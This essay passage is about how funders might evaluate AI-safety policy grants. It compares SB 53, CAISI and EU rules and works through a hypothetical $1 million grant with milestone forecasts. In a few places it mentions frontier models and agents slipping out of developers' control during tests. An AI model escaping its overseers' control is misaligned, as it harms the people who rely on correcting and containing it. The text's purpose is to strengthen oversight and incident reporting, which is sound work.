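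Even a published series could mislead. The California governor's November proposals include wider incident reporting, and if legislators agree, the number of reports will probably jump even if models have become safer. Officials could keep the years comparable by marking every report that would have met the old definition. The statute also lets the emergency office designate federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own. If companies then reported to the federal government instead, California's count could fall even if the number of incidents did not.

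Incident counts also depend on the amount of testing. If incidents rose from 100 to 150 while the hours that agents spent in tests tripled, the rate per hour would have halved. That would suggest the safeguards had improved, but outsiders would still face 50 more incidents.

Companies may hold a further list. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use this agreement. A Frontier Model Forum brief cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have already dealt with similar information-sharing problems. If an independent body could compare the companies' list with the state's, it might find missing reports without waiting for a victim to come forward.

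### Three policies, as of December 2026

This table applies the nine indicators to SB 53, CAISI (the American testing centre, now called CAISSI) and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

| Policy | Good evidence | Partial evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Duties in force since January 2026 | Ten posts proposed | Posts filled, reports received, violations corrected, releases changed because of the law |
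| CAISI | Testing agreements with five developers, two flaws fixed in 2025 | $10 million budget, new guidance on incidents during tests | Unreleased American models tested in 2026, faults fixed since 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties in force since August 2025, power to test models since August 2026 | 36 evaluation staff, requests for information sent | Faults corrected, releases changed, effect on safeguards |

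Some of the nine indicators will never produce evidence for these policies as they stand. SB 53 neither lets the state test models nor requires audits. CAISI can't require developers to submit models for testing either. But according to the newsletter AI Central, the White House considered making pre-release tests mandatory after Anthropic's Mythos model showed alarming skill at finding software flaws in April 2026.

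The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, and SB 53 has the largest number of important unknowns. California could resolve one of them by publishing how many of the ten proposed posts it has filled.

### When the evidence comes after the next grant

A funder who renews grants every year can't wait for most of these indicators. SB 53's first public incident summary is due about 15 months after the governor signed the law, and the Illinois audits will begin about 18 months after enactment. By then an advocacy group may have started two more campaigns or run out of money.

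The objection is strongest for people who expect the worst danger soon. If a funder thinks 2027 and 2028 will be the most dangerous years, an audit result from 2029 will come too late to improve its most important grants. The funder can put more weight on the early rows of the table, since a weakened provision is visible on the day of signature and a missing budget line within a year. It can also get some of the later evidence sooner by paying researchers to look for incidents before a state publishes its yearly report.

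Later-stage evidence about one law can also guide a decision about another. If California's emergency office receives almost no reports in its first year, a funder should take that into account before paying to promote the same wording in a fourth state.

Late results are also hard to credit to one grantee. A company might fix a dangerous fault because an advocate improved a definition, an official asked a good question or a journalist called. A group that wrote the definition could do excellent work and still see the legislature refuse to pay for staff.

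But credit for a bill's passage is hardly easier to assign, because several groups usually work on the same bill and can all claim credit. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California. In a field that small, a funder could interview most of the people involved, along with some legislative staff and opponents of the bill, and ask what each group changed.

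A funder can sensibly judge grantees by the work they control and its own strategy by the late indicators. Grantees should answer for whether they noticed a harmful amendment or gave the agency usable advice, and the funder for having chosen a type of law that developers can satisfy without becoming safer. This gives grantees less reason to care about results years away, so the funder should consider those results when choosing which campaigns to support next.

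### A sample grant

Suppose a funder is considering giving $1 million to a group that wants to widen the set of incidents developers must report under SB 53. The group's bill would require them to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The group and all the numbers are invented.

The funder sets aside $450,000 for the campaign in 2027, $400,000 for implementation and $150,000 for a separate team to search independently for incidents. The implementation money pays for people to attend budget hearings, help the emergency office write guidance, and answer companies' questions about the new definition. If the bill fails, the group can spend the implementation money on improving reporting under the existing law, so it would not lose $400,000 by abandoning a bill that amendments had ruined.

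Before the campaign starts, the funder and the group each write down the chance that the governor will sign the bill by October 2027 with the trigger intact. The funder's forecast is 30 percent. They also define "intact" in advance to mean that the duty covers tests and does not depend on injury. If legislators put the injury requirement back, the milestone has failed even if the governor signs the bill.

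California laws usually take effect the following January, so the new duty would begin in January 2028. The funder counts the law as working if reports lead developers to fix dangerous faults they would otherwise have left alone. Once the governor has signed an intact bill, the funder puts the chance of this at 25 percent, and it sets three later milestones. Each row of the table assumes the milestones above it were met.

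| Date | Milestone | Forecast | Chance the law works if met | Chance if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | The emergency office has filled its new posts | 60% | 38% | 6% |
| January 2029 | At least three companies have filed reports | 70% | 51% | 6% |
| July 2029 | Companies had reported at least half of the incidents that researchers found | 51% | 81% | 21% |

The funder judges that a law that will work has a 90 percent chance of having its posts filled by the first milestone, and a law that won't work has a 50 percent chance. Out of 100 such laws, 25 would work and 75 would not. About 22.5 of the 25 and 37.5 of the 75 would meet the milestone, so 38 percent of the 60 laws that met it would work. Of the 40 that missed it, only 2.5, or 6 percent, would work. The second row uses the same method with chances of 95 and 55 percent, and the third uses 80 and 20 percent.

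The third milestone arrives last but changes the estimate the most, moving it to either 81 or 21 percent. Checking it costs $150,000, less than a sixth of the grant, and the funder can use the same researchers to check reporting in other states.

If a milestone fails, the funder first finds out why, because a missed date can mean different things:

- The work is late. If the legislature approved the posts but hiring is slow, the funder sets one new date, no more than six months away, and records a new forecast. It doesn't extend the date twice.
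- The evidence is hidden. If the office refuses to say how many posts it has filled, the funder should lower its estimate by less. If offices stay silent 60 percent of the time when a law will work and 80 percent when it won't, silence lowers the chance from 25 to 20 percent.
- The step has failed. If the legislature refused to fund the posts, or companies stopped reporting, the funder uses the figure in the last column.

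If the chance is below 10 percent, the funder stops paying for implementation unless the group can name a specific fix that it can afford. For example, posts may be empty because the salary is too low, and the legislature could raise it in the next budget. The funder would need a written forecast that the fix will bring the chance back above 25 percent, and would allow only one attempt. Having no reports from companies is harder to excuse, because OpenAI alone has lost control of agents during tests so often that it would be difficult to believe nothing happened.

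The recorded forecasts also show whose judgement to trust next time. If the funder gave the posts a 60 percent chance of being filled, the group gave them 85 percent, and they stayed empty, the funder's squared error is 0.36 and the group's is 0.72. One result proves little, but if a group is overconfident on most of its forecasts, the funder should discount the next one. The funder shouldn't cut a group's funding for making honest low forecasts, or the group will stop making them.

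The funder also has to decide how much one failure should lower its forecast for similar bills. If the original 25 percent rested on little evidence, the funder could treat it as one success in four imaginary past cases. One real failure would lower the forecast to one in five, or 20 percent, and three would lower it to one in seven, or 14 percent. But if three states copied the same wording and their laws failed because of it, the funder should count them as roughly one failure.
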